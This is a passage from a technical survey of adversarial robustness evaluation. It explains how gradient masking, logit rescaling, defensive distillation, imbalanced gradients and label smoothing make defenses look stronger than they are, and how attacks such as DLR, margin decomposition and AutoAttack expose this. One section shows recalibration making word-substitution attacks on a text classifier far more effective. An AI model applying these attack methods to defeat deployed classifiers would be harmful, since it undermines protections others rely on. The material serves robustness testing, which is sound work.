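The first and third rows use the same loss function and number of steps, and the 39-point difference comes from dividing the outputs. DLR did worse than the margin loss here, so a loss that is unaffected by rescaling isn't necessarily the strongest on every network.

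The fourth row uses a scale that Yu and colleagues derived from an analysis of rounding errors. While the model is still right, the part of the gradient that matters most to the attack is

c(1 − p)(∇z_j − ∇z_y)

where c is the factor that multiplies the logits and p is the probability of the correct class after this rescaling. If c is large, 1 − p vanishes. If c is small, the product is small because of c itself. Rounding does the least relative damage at the c in between that makes c(1 − p) largest. For three classes with equal wrong logits, this happens when the correct class leads by about 1.46.

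Rescaling alone can introduce the fault in a network with usable gradients. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) multiplied the logits of a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. The network's accuracy under PGD changed markedly with the factor. Another attack replaced the logits with the cosines of the angles between the network's last-layer features and its class weights. Its results were stable because rescaling the logits doesn't change those angles.

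### Defensive distillation

The same failure misled researchers before PGD became the standard attack. Defensive distillation, a 2016 defense, relies on dividing the logits by a temperature T before the softmax. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) and its critics describe the procedure the same way.

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities as soft labels. A handwritten digit might be 80% a seven and 20% a one.
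3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at T = 100.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network.

Soft labels were meant to reduce overfitting, and with it the blind spots that attackers exploit. In early tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an attack that changes a few pixels succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the improvement to the size of the logits. During training, the second network's logits must be about 100 times larger to produce the same probabilities, and they are no longer scaled down once T is set back to 1. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. In most cases, the wrong-class probabilities and the gradient rounded to zero in 32-bit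 arithmetic.

Both versions of the original attack failed on such a network. The version that followed the probabilities had no gradient, and the one that followed the logits gave equal weight to every class, so a change from −100 to −90 counted as much as a change from 10 to 0, although only the second affects the decision. Carlini and Wagner first divided the logits by T, then used the resulting probabilities, and made two small changes to how the attack picks pixels. Their attack made the distilled network give a chosen wrong answer on 96.4% of images, while altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

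A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defense by changing the loss instead. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* first compared seven losses on an ordinary MNIST classifier, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. In one setting, a margin computed from the logits succeeded on every image, while a margin computed from the probabilities succeeded on only 44%. Cross-entropy also succeeded on every image, but its changes were about 25% larger in the ℓ2 norm. On distilled networks, where cross-entropy had no gradient, attacks based on the logit margin succeeded on every image for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, under three measures of the change's size. Distillation did raise the average ℓ2 change needed, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. This benefit was much smaller than the fall in attack success from 91% to 0.5% had suggested.

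Dividing the logits by T gave FGSM a usable gradient, but FGSM still failed against the distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. FGSM was a weak attack in this setting anyway, since it reached a random target class on only 42% of digits even without distillation.

### The same fault by accident, and in text

Large logits can also arise without an intended defense. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a CIFAR-10 network without explicit regularization and found that the images on which FGSM failed had larger logit margins and smaller gradients than the rest. Accuracy under FGSM was 14.04% with the network's own gradients and 13.22% with gradients from a separately trained network. The difference is under one point, but using the network's own gradients should not make the attack weaker. One image that resisted the first attack but not the second had a cross-entropy loss of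 zero.

*CE-based white-box adversarial attacks will not work using super-fitting* (2022) presents the vanishing gradient as a defense, six years after Carlini and Wagner's results. It derives the zero gradient much as above and concludes that the method will withstand future attacks based on cross-entropy. The derivation holds for an attacker who never rescales the logits, but real attackers can rescale them or use another loss.

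Language classifiers have the same weakness, even though attacks on text usually search for replacement words or characters. Many of these searches choose replacements by how much each one changes the model's probabilities, so they have little guidance when the probabilities barely move. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) lowered the temperature of a trained film-review classifier with a clean accuracy of 88.96%. This left all its answers unchanged and raised its average confidence to 99.98%. They then attacked it with and without recalibration, which here means choosing the temperature that makes the correct labels of a validation set most probable.

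| Attack | Original model | Overconfident model | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE (words) | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% |
| TextFooler (words) | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| PWWS (words) | 20.42% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% |

The attacker needs the recalibrated model only for the search. Raina and colleagues ran the resulting texts through the overconfident model, so the errors in the last column are that model's errors. They also found unintended overconfidence in a model trained with a method that normalizes gradients. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 56.54%, and recalibration cut this to 18.36%.

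Recalibration worked less well on a model that Raina and colleagues had made underconfident, with nearly equal probabilities for both classes. Its accuracy under DeepWordBug was 32.18% before recalibration and 31.52% after. Searching directly for the temperature at which the attack did most damage reduced accuracy to 21.98%. They recommend that every robustness evaluation include some form of temperature scaling. This check can also confirm that a gain is real. Even after recalibration, training a model at T = 200 raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 18.79% to 26.83%.

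### Reading a gap between losses

Rescaling lowered accuracy under cross-entropy by 39 points on the network of Atzmon and colleagues, and by 0.6 to 3.2 points on the 14 other CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and colleagues attacked under an ℓ∞ bound. A difference of a few points between losses is therefore normal, while a difference of tens of points is strong evidence of masking.

Rescaling then tests whether the attack failed because of the size of the logits. The evaluator divides the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, or by the gap between the top two, and repeats the attack. The division has to come before the softmax, because dividing the loss or the gradient afterwards leaves a zero gradient at zero. Each scale requires one more run of the attack. Counting the zero entries in the gradient takes less computation, only one backward pass per image. The original network should also misclassify an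 altered image found at any scale, so the union rule can combine the results.

If the rescaled attack closes the gap, the scale was the cause. If a gap remains, the gradients have some other defect, such as pointing the wrong way. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, a network trained with a method called MMA had 47.69% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 47.05% under the best rescaled version, but only 39.76% under AutoAttack. Cross-entropy and DLR can also agree on a network that isn't robust, because neither loss gets a useful gradient at any scale when the network's output changes only in jumps.

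## Imbalanced gradients: when the cross-entropy attack is steered the wrong way

The network trained with MMA had a cross-entropy gradient that led the attack in a poor direction. Rescaling did little because the gradient hadn't vanished.

On some other defenses, this fault causes a much larger error. The table compares the accuracies Croce and Hein measured on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 with those the defenses' designers had published.

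| Defense | Published | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scatter (Zhang and Wang) | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% |
| Adversarial Interpolation (Zhang and Xu) | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% |
| Bilateral training (Wang and Zhang) | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% |

Both attacks used APGD and differed mainly in the loss. Between 42% and 57% of the images that survived the cross-entropy attack were in fact vulnerable. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) traced errors like these to the way a loss adds up its terms. An attack can raise the margin loss z_max − z_y by raising the highest wrong-class logit or by lowering the correct one. If the two require opposite changes to the image, the term with the larger gradient sets the attack's direction, which may be the wrong one.

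### A one-dimensional example

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a single number as input, x = 0, which an attacker may move by up to 2 in either direction. Class 1 is correct, and the classifier errs when z₂ exceeds z₁. They draw the scores as curves, and the values below are made up to fit their description.

| x | Correct score z₁ | Wrong score z₂ | Margin z₂ − z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
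| 0 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose that at x = 0 the wrong score has a slope of −0.5 and the correct score a slope of −1.5. The margin then has a slope of −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, so an attack on the margin moves right. It stops at x = 2, where the margin has risen from −2 to −1 but the answer is still correct. An attack that only raises the wrong score, z₂, moves left. The correct score rises too, but the wrong score overtakes it before x = −2, so the classifier gives the wrong answer.

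The cross-entropy attack goes wrong in the same way. With two classes, its gradient is p₂(∇z₂ − ∇z₁), which is the margin's gradient times a positive number. Rescaling the logits changes that number but not its sign, so PGD still moves to the right.

In one dimension, a random start far enough to the left would let the attack succeed. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a random start is much less likely to land in the right region.

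### The gradient imbalance ratio

In an image, the two terms can conflict at some pixels and agree at others. Ma and colleagues measure the conflict with the gradient imbalance ratio, which uses only pixels where ∇z_max and ∇(−z_y) have opposite signs. At each of these pixels, the term with the larger absolute gradient dominates. Let r₁ be the sum of |∇z_max + ∇(−z_y)| over the pixels that z_max dominates, and r₂ the same sum over the pixels that −z_y dominates. The ratio is

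max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

and is therefore never below 1. Here is the calculation for three pixels.

| Pixel | ∇z_max | ∇(−z_y) | Sum | Dominant term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −z_y |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −z_y |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | z_max |

The terms conflict at all three pixels. The correct-class term dominates the first two, so r₂ = 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, r₁ = 0.2, and the ratio is 4. PGD would darken pixel 1 and brighten pixel 2, although the opposite changes would raise the wrong class's logit.

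Averaged over 1,000 test images, the ratio was much higher for some defenses than for an ordinary network or one trained with PGD. But the ratio describes the gradient at only one point, and the imbalance may shrink once the attack moves, so it can't be used to tell how much an attack overestimates robustness. The defense MART had a higher ratio than Sense and JARN-AT1, yet under the untargeted attack that Ma and colleagues designed to get around the imbalance, it kept about 12 points more accuracy than Sense and 34 more than JARN-AT1.

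A more direct test is to run PGD on each term separately. On a network with balanced gradients, either term alone should make a weaker attack than the full margin, because it leaves out half of the information. Ma and colleagues found this for standard adversarial training. But on Feature Scatter, Adversarial Interpolation, bilateral training and Sense, raising z_max alone fooled the network on more images than the full margin did. When they moved one image in the direction that lowers the correct logit, the margin stayed flat, but it rose steeply when they moved the image in the opposite direction.

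### Margin decomposition

Ma and colleagues turned this test into an attack called margin decomposition. It follows one term before it follows both.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. For 20 steps, follow a single term. Raise z_max on one restart, lower z_y on the next, and keep alternating.
3. For the remaining 80 steps, follow the full margin z_max − z_y.
4. Begin each stage with a step size of 2ε and shrink it gradually to zero.
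5. Keep the altered image with the highest margin across all restarts.

The early steps move the image to a point where the full margin has a more useful gradient. On Adversarial Interpolation, the attack fooled the network on 45.18% of test images. Leaving out the second stage lowered this to 44.53%, and swapping the stages lowered it to 43.17%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from attacking the terms separately, and doing so first helps.

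Ma and colleagues tested 17 defenses on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and compared their attack with four baselines of 100 steps each: cross-entropy PGD, a margin attack, APGD with the untargeted DLR loss, and ODI, which uses its first two steps to move the logits in a random direction and then attacks the margin. For six defenses, their attack lowered accuracy by over two points more than the strongest baseline did. These six appear below, with standard adversarial training for comparison.

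| Defense | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | ODI | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 52.87% | 50.85% | 45.07% |
| Feature Scatter | 69.35% | 69.56% | 51.82% | 44.89% | 42.16% |
| Bilateral training | 61.20% | 61.50% | 46.36% | 44.73% | 39.39% |
| Sense | 60.61% | 60.68% | 50.54% | 46.32% | 39.91% |
| MMA | 47.96% | 48.10% | 46.39% | 46.43% | 43.82% |
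| JARN-AT1 | 19.36% | 50.15% | 20.57% | 19.73% | 17.32% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 51.49% | 51.22% | 47.23% | 44.70% |

The two-point threshold understates the fault for anyone who relies on cross-entropy. The first four defenses lost between 20 and 28 points compared with PGD alone. Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter were the two most robust of all 17 defenses under cross-entropy PGD, but came tenth and fourteenth under margin decomposition.

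The journal version, *Imbalanced gradients* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), ran a larger test on 24 defenses, and 11 of them lost more than one point of accuracy. Margin decomposition's advantage shrinks when the baselines also try every wrong class as a target. Targeted DLR then left Adversarial Interpolation with 37.53% accuracy, and targeted margin decomposition left it with 37.54%. Margin decomposition was ahead by more than one point only on bilateral training and Sense. Its main value is thus that it explains the failure and finds it with an untargeted attack.

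### Why the usual checks miss it

Athalye and colleagues' paper on obfuscated gradients lists five warning signs, and Ma and colleagues found none of them in the four defenses with the most imbalance. PGD fooled each network more often than one-step FGSM did. With no effective limit on the change, PGD succeeded on every image. Attacks transferred from an ordinary network succeeded only 9% to 11% of the time. SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, did slightly worse than PGD. For 1,000 images that had survived PGD, 100,000 random points around each image produced no errors.

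These results make sense if the gradient is accurate but points in the wrong direction. SPSA estimates the slope of a loss, so when that loss is imbalanced, a good estimate points in the same wrong direction as the true gradient. This probably explains why SPSA's results agreed with PGD's on Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation in Gomes's tests. When Ma and colleagues used the two-stage losses with SPSA, its success rate on Feature Scatter rose from 28.2% to 45.6%, still without access to the network's gradients.

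Another black-box attack, the random search in AutoAttack called Square Attack, does expose the problem. In Croce and Hein's tests, it reduced Feature Scatter's robust accuracy to 59.12%, compared with 64.42% for APGD with cross-entropy. It also beat APGD by three to five points on Adversarial Interpolation and bilateral training. A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, so all three defenses looked suspicious. Whether this check catches the fault therefore depends on which black-box attack the evaluator uses.

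More computation helps only a little. Ma and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps from each of 100 random starts, or 40,000 steps per image. Accuracy fell from 72.48% to 70.70% on Adversarial Interpolation and from 68.64% to 64.10% on Feature Scatter. Adding momentum made PGD weaker on both, perhaps because momentum carries a bad direction forward. Larger steps helped more. In Croce and Hein's comparison, raising PGD's step size from ε/4 to 2ε cut Feature Scatter's accuracy under cross-entropy from 66.79% to 57.31%. They regard PGD with such large steps as a kind of informed random search, and on most other networks it was a weaker attack than PGD with smaller steps.

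### Label smoothing

Feature Scatter, Adversarial Interpolation and bilateral training all use label smoothing. An ordinary training label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing takes a share δ from the correct class and divides it equally among the others. With ten classes and δ = 0.5, the target is 0.5 for the correct class and about 0.056 for each wrong one.

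A network that matches these targets has a correct-class logit only log 9, or about 2.2, above the rest. Since 1 − p_y is 0.5, cross-entropy has plenty of gradient, unlike in the overconfident networks whose gradients round to zero. But training also keeps the wrong-class logits equal to one another. Ma and colleagues suspect that this makes them less responsive to changes in the image, so that ∇z_max becomes small and −z_y dominates.

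They tested the idea by training the same kind of network with and without smoothing at δ = 0.5.

| Training | FGSM | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, smoothed labels | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 56.88% | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, smoothed labels | 59.10% | 51.15% | 44.54% |

In both pairs, smoothing raised the imbalance ratio and accuracy under PGD (by 10.86 and 5.83 points), but not accuracy under margin decomposition. Smoothing is not the only cause of imbalanced gradients, since MMA, Sense and JARN-AT1 train differently. MMA, for example, stops altering a training image as soon as the network misclassifies it, which may also leave the wrong classes with similar scores. Ma and colleagues offer explanations for these three defenses but no comparable experiment.

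In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced a much larger false appearance of robustness. Their training method, Mask-AT, combines one-step FGSM, a random start of up to six times ε, and label smoothing. Without smoothing, PGD reduced accuracy to zero, as it does on other networks that have collapsed in one-step training. As they increased the smoothing parameter δ to 0.75, accuracy under a 20-step PGD rose to about 75%, while clean accuracy stayed high. An evaluator who had learned from the FGSM cases to trust PGD would have judged this network robust. When Naseer and colleagues trained with ten attack steps instead of one, most of the false robustness disappeared.

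They also give a proof that smoothed labels produce weaker training gradients and therefore a flatter loss near the training images. The gradient for the correct class's logit is p_y − 1 with ordinary labels and p_y − (1 − δ) with smoothed ones. The smoothed gradient is smaller early in training, when p_y is low. But at p_y = 0.99 and δ = 0.5, its magnitude is 0.49, while the ordinary gradient's is 0.01. The argument therefore doesn't hold throughout training, and the Mask-AT experiment is better evidence.

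To expose the masking, Naseer and colleagues designed a diagnostic attack, the guided projected gradient attack (G-PGA). It takes directions from a surrogate, a second network whose training does not mask gradients. Let f be the network under attack, h the surrogate, x the original image and x′ the altered one. G-PGA raises

CE( f(x′)/‖f(x′)‖ ∘ h(x′), y ) + log( eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) )

where ∘ multiplies two lists of logits entry by entry, a is the cosine similarity between f(x′) and h(x′), and b is the similarity between f(x′) and f(x). The cross-entropy part normalizes the target's logits and weights them by the surrogate's. The other part pulls the target's output toward the surrogate's output on the altered image and away from its own original output. Each update is otherwise an ordinary PGD step.

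The next table compares PGD and a margin attack, each run for 100 steps, with G-PGA run for 50 steps. All three training methods use smoothed labels.

| Dataset | Training | PGD | Margin | G-PGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD training | 46.8% | 45.8% | 44.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feature Scatter | 68.6% | 60.6% | 40.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mask-AT | 72.9% | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD training | 25.6% | 23.6% | 23.4% |
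| CIFAR-100 | Feature Scatter | 42.0% | 24.6% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mask-AT | 39.5% | 25.2% | 1.6% |

Smoothing did little harm to the evaluation when the training attack took many steps. The gap for PGD training on CIFAR-10 is about two points here but more than six in Ma and colleagues' experiment, so its size varies even for similar networks. G-PGA can also miss vulnerable images. It left Feature Scatter with 40.9% accuracy, compared with 37.29% under targeted DLR, though G-PGA needs far fewer steps.

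*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, a 2020 study, also describes the robustness from smoothing as "incomplete" and lists larger steps, restarts and different starting points as ways to break it. Larger steps also strengthened the attack on Feature Scatter, but 100 restarts removed fewer than five points.

### The margin loss goes wrong too

The margin loss exposed the weakness of Atzmon and colleagues' network, but it can also overestimate robustness, so it should not become the new reference. On Adversarial Interpolation, Ma and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 73.05% with cross-entropy and 73.12% with the margin loss, when the true value was at most 45.07%. The two results were close because the same term steered both attacks in the wrong direction. Trying every wrong class as the margin loss's target still left robust accuracy at 66.30%.

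Differentiating each loss shows how strongly it pushes each logit. The table does this for a correctly classified image with logits (4, 1, 0.9). The two wrong classes have nearly equal logits, as label smoothing encourages. Each loss is scaled so that its largest push has size 1, and a negative number means that the attack lowers the logit.

| Loss | Correct class | Runner-up | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
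| Cross-entropy | −1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Margin | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.03 | 1 | −0.97 |

Cross-entropy divides the weight it puts on raising wrong logits among all the wrong classes. With ten classes and equal wrong logits, each wrong class would get a ninth of the weight that the correct class gets. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that, on the imbalanced networks, the cross-entropy attack did about as well as one that only lowered the correct logit. The margin loss puts all of that weight on one wrong class, but if that class's gradient is small, the correct-class term still mostly determines the attack's direction.

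DLR behaves differently because the correct-class logit z_y appears in both its numerator and its denominator. If z_j is the runner-up's logit and z_k the third-highest, the weight on lowering z_y is proportional to z_j − z_k. When the wrong classes are nearly equal, this difference is close to zero, so the term that misdirects the cross-entropy attack almost disappears. This seems to be a side benefit, since DLR's designers introduced the denominator to remove the effect of rescaling. The benefit is largest on the CIFAR-100 version of Feature Scatter, where Naseer and colleagues measured 44.8% under APGD with cross-entropy and 3.0% with DLR.

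DLR has its own weakness here because it puts almost as much weight on lowering the third class's score as on closing the gap between the correct class and the runner-up, and lowering the third class doesn't help close that gap. In Croce and Hein's tests, its untargeted form left Adversarial Interpolation with 49.40% robust accuracy, 12 points more than the targeted form did. Across their networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than five points better. DLR is therefore the safer choice, but an evaluator who used it alone would still overestimate the robustness of some defenses.

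*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) uses a loss based on the margin between probabilities instead of logits and reports better results than earlier individual attacks. The paper still builds two attack ensembles around it.

### Cross-entropy first, then DLR

An attack can also change its loss partway through a run. Margin decomposition switches between the parts of one loss, and *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) switches between whole losses. Combining cross-entropy with the margin loss in one PGD run lowered robust accuracy by 1.05 points on average, and combining it with DLR lowered accuracy by 1.39. The paper concludes that no loss is reliable enough on its own.

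In 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested a very early switch from cross-entropy to DLR in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. Their attack uses cross-entropy for the gradient that APGD computes before its main loop, and DLR for the loop itself. An extended version adds a few steps at the start of the loop that push the image away from the class ranked tenth, and drops these steps once the choice of class has settled. The table shows accuracy for four adversarially trained networks of the same design at ε = 8/255, each attacked for 100 steps from one start.

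| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28% | 44.06% | 68.27% | 37.43% |
| DLR | 68.23% | 39.59% | 66.21% | 32.52% |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 43.01% | 67.51% | 36.45% |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 39.00% | 65.11% | 31.44% |
| Extended version | 67.44% | 38.94% | 64.72% | 31.40% |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 38.81% | 64.02% | 31.28% |

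Using cross-entropy first and DLR second gave a stronger attack than DLR alone on every network, while the reverse order was weaker than DLR alone. The extended version took about as long as an ordinary untargeted attack. It was five to eight times faster than targeted DLR in the runs with one start, but less than twice as fast with five restarts on four other networks. Targeted DLR left accuracy 0.01 to 0.70 points lower than the extended version did on all 12 networks in the study.

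None of the 12 networks came from the six defenses that Ma and colleagues found most affected. The results therefore show that the sequence saves time on well-trained networks, where the losses already agree to within a few points, but not that one cross-entropy gradient followed by DLR would overcome a strong imbalance.

The study also combined the untargeted attacks with targeted DLR. On one CIFAR-100 network, targeted DLR alone left 44.51% accuracy. Adding the extended attack lowered this to 44.39%, while adding plain DLR instead lowered it to 44.31%, even though plain DLR was weaker when run alone (it left 45.10%, against 44.67% for the extended attack).

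## AutoAttack and attack pools: many attacks as the reference

Plain DLR lowered the combined score on that network because it succeeded on some images where targeted DLR had failed. AutoAttack relies on the same effect. Croce and Hein built it in 2020 from four attacks that search in different ways. They fixed all the settings in advance and applied the union rule, so an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack soon replaced cross-entropy PGD as the usual reference for image classifiers.

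### Four attacks in sequence

In the table below, a pass is one forward or one backward computation through the network.

| Attack | What guides the search | Runs per image | Passes, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | Gradient of the cross-entropy loss | 1 run of 100 steps | 200 |
| Targeted APGD | Gradient of the targeted DLR loss | 9 runs of 100 steps | 1,800 |
| FAB | Estimated distance to an error | 9 runs of 100 steps | 2,700 |
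| Square Attack | The network's scores, without gradients | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

The nine runs target the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Each attack runs only on the images on which all earlier attacks failed. An image needs at most 200 passes if the first attack succeeds and about 9,700 if all four fail, so robust networks take the longest to test.

APGD removes the need to choose a step size for PGD. With a fixed step size, Croce and Hein found that the loss usually stopped rising after a few steps, so extra steps added little. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range of a pixel, and decides at set checkpoints whether to halve it. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

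- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the image with the highest loss so far and searches around it in smaller steps. With ε = 8/255, the step size starts at 16 brightness levels and can shrink to 1/16 of a level. Each update also adds a quarter of the previous movement as momentum.

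Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. They used the best PGD version for each network as the comparison, and APGD was still stronger on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, where very large steps worked best.

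### FAB: the smallest change that causes an error

The two APGD attacks look for the highest loss within a fixed bound. FAB, short for fast adaptive boundary attack, instead looks for the smallest change that makes the network err. Near the current image, it treats the logits as linear functions of the pixels. The ℓ∞ distance to the point where wrong class j overtakes the correct class y is then about

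|z_j − z_y| / ‖∇z_j − ∇z_y‖₁

If the correct class leads by 2 and the absolute values in the gradient difference add up to 100, the estimated distance is 0.02, or about 5/255. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies both the lead and the sum by 100, so the estimate doesn't change. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* describes the search as follows.

1. Estimate the boundary between the correct class and the target class from the logits and gradients at the current image.
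2. Find the nearest point on this boundary to the current image and the nearest point to the original image. Move to a weighted average of the two, then slightly past it.
3. If the network errs there, save the image if it is the closest error so far, and go 10% of the way back toward the original.
4. After the last step, search along the line between the original and the best altered image for an error that is closer still.

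Pulling the search toward the original image in step 2 keeps it from ending at a misclassified point far away. Since FAB returns a distance for every image, one run estimates robust accuracy at every ε. But FAB uses the local gradient to estimate where the boundary is, so it can fail where the gradient makes that estimate inaccurate.

### Square Attack: a search without gradients

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search, one of the simplest optimization methods. It changes part of the image at random, runs the network and keeps the change only if it reduces the correct class's lead over the other classes.

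The ℓ∞ version starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each color channel at +ε or −ε, because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to such patterns. Each later step picks a square at a random position and sets each of its color channels to +ε or −ε. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. In a 32 × 32 image, a square that covers 5% of the image is seven pixels wide, and after its area has been halved four times, it is two pixels wide. Nearly every pixel stays at the edge of its allowed range, which is where successful ℓ∞ changes usually lie.

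Square Attack only compares scores before and after a change, without estimating the slope of the loss as SPSA does. It can still fail, since Andriushchenko and colleagues prove only that a variant of their search approaches a point where the gradient is zero if the function is smooth, and such a point need not be an adversarial example.

### The 2020 test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers on defenses. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. In the one exception, AutoAttack gave 52.84% and the paper 52.81%, but the paper's result came from a PGD variant with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation. (Some of the published figures came from only part of the test set, so small differences mean little.)

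A single well-chosen attack would have revealed most of these overestimates. Targeted DLR alone brought accuracy below the published figure for 45 networks, FAB for 39, cross-entropy for 21 and Square Attack for 17. But each of the four did badly on at least one network. The table shows three CIFAR-10 networks on which at least one attack failed, along with Mądry and colleagues' network for comparison.

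| Network | Clean | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |

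For each attack, Croce and Hein measured how far it fell short of the best of the four on the same network. The largest shortfall was 89 points for cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and under 12 for targeted DLR. An evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have judged the network in the first row almost completely robust, although it had no robustness.

DLR's good record partly reflects the networks in the test, most of which were trained with variants of adversarial training. It was never the weakest of the four attacks in the table, but it left accuracy 12 points too high on Xiao and colleagues' network. The FAB paper remarks that no attack is best everywhere, since the best choice depends on the network, the data and the computing time. Even two attacks with similar scores may succeed on different images. On the network with bilateral training, targeted DLR left 29.73%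 accuracy and FAB 29.10%, but all four attacks together left 26.93%.

### What a win without gradients reveals

FAB didn't fool Xiao and colleagues' network on any image the network had classified correctly, so accuracy stayed at its clean level. Square Attack, which has less information, lowered it to 20.44%. The defense, k-winners-take-all, sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations remain and make the logits jump, so the slope at one point barely helps predict the logits at nearby points. This is probably why FAB's estimates of the decision boundary were useless.

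Square Attack's stronger result is a sign of masked gradients, but it doesn't show how many errors remain. When the team behind the leaderboard described below restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, accuracy fell from AutoAttack's 18.50% to 7.40%. So 60% of the images that had survived AutoAttack were vulnerable.

Square Attack can also be the strongest attack on networks whose designers did not try to disrupt the gradients. On handwritten digits, it was the strongest or tied for strongest of the four attacks on all nine networks tested. Mądry and colleagues' digit network had 90.57% accuracy under both APGD attacks and 88.56% under Square Attack.

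Most of AutoAttack's computation goes into attacks that rarely change the result on ordinary robust networks. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with different parts switched off. On three well-trained networks under the ℓ∞ bound, adding FAB and Square Attack to the two APGD attacks raised the success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, while the average number of passes through the network rose more than fourfold (from 1,440 to 6,683 in one case). On a k-winners-take-all network, however, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

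Melis and colleagues recommend the two APGD attacks for standard robust networks and the full set when an evaluator suspects masked gradients. However, evaluators often first suspect masked gradients because Square Attack beats the other attacks. Leaving it out saves time but removes this warning, so it seems safer to run it on at least some of the images.

### Randomized networks, where cross-entropy did best

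Croce and Hein also tested nine settings with randomized defenses, whose output for the same image can vary between runs. In three, they used expectation over transformation, averaging 20 gradients for each APGD step. In the other six, where randomness had little influence, they attacked without averaging. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure in all nine settings, and by more than 10 points in seven.

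Cross-entropy was the strongest single attack in all nine settings, ahead of DLR by 0.6 to 5.4 points. This is one reason Croce and Hein kept it in AutoAttack, despite its failures elsewhere. But these results are weaker evidence than nine separate tests would be. The six settings without averaging came from one family of networks, and the team attacked one member at two values of ε, then reused the altered images on the others. The DLR attack was also the untargeted version, which had been weaker than the targeted one on nearly all the deterministic CIFAR-10 networks.

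FAB was poorly suited to these defenses because it returns images on or just past the boundary, where a little randomness in the network can restore the correct answer.

### A minimal test and a public leaderboard

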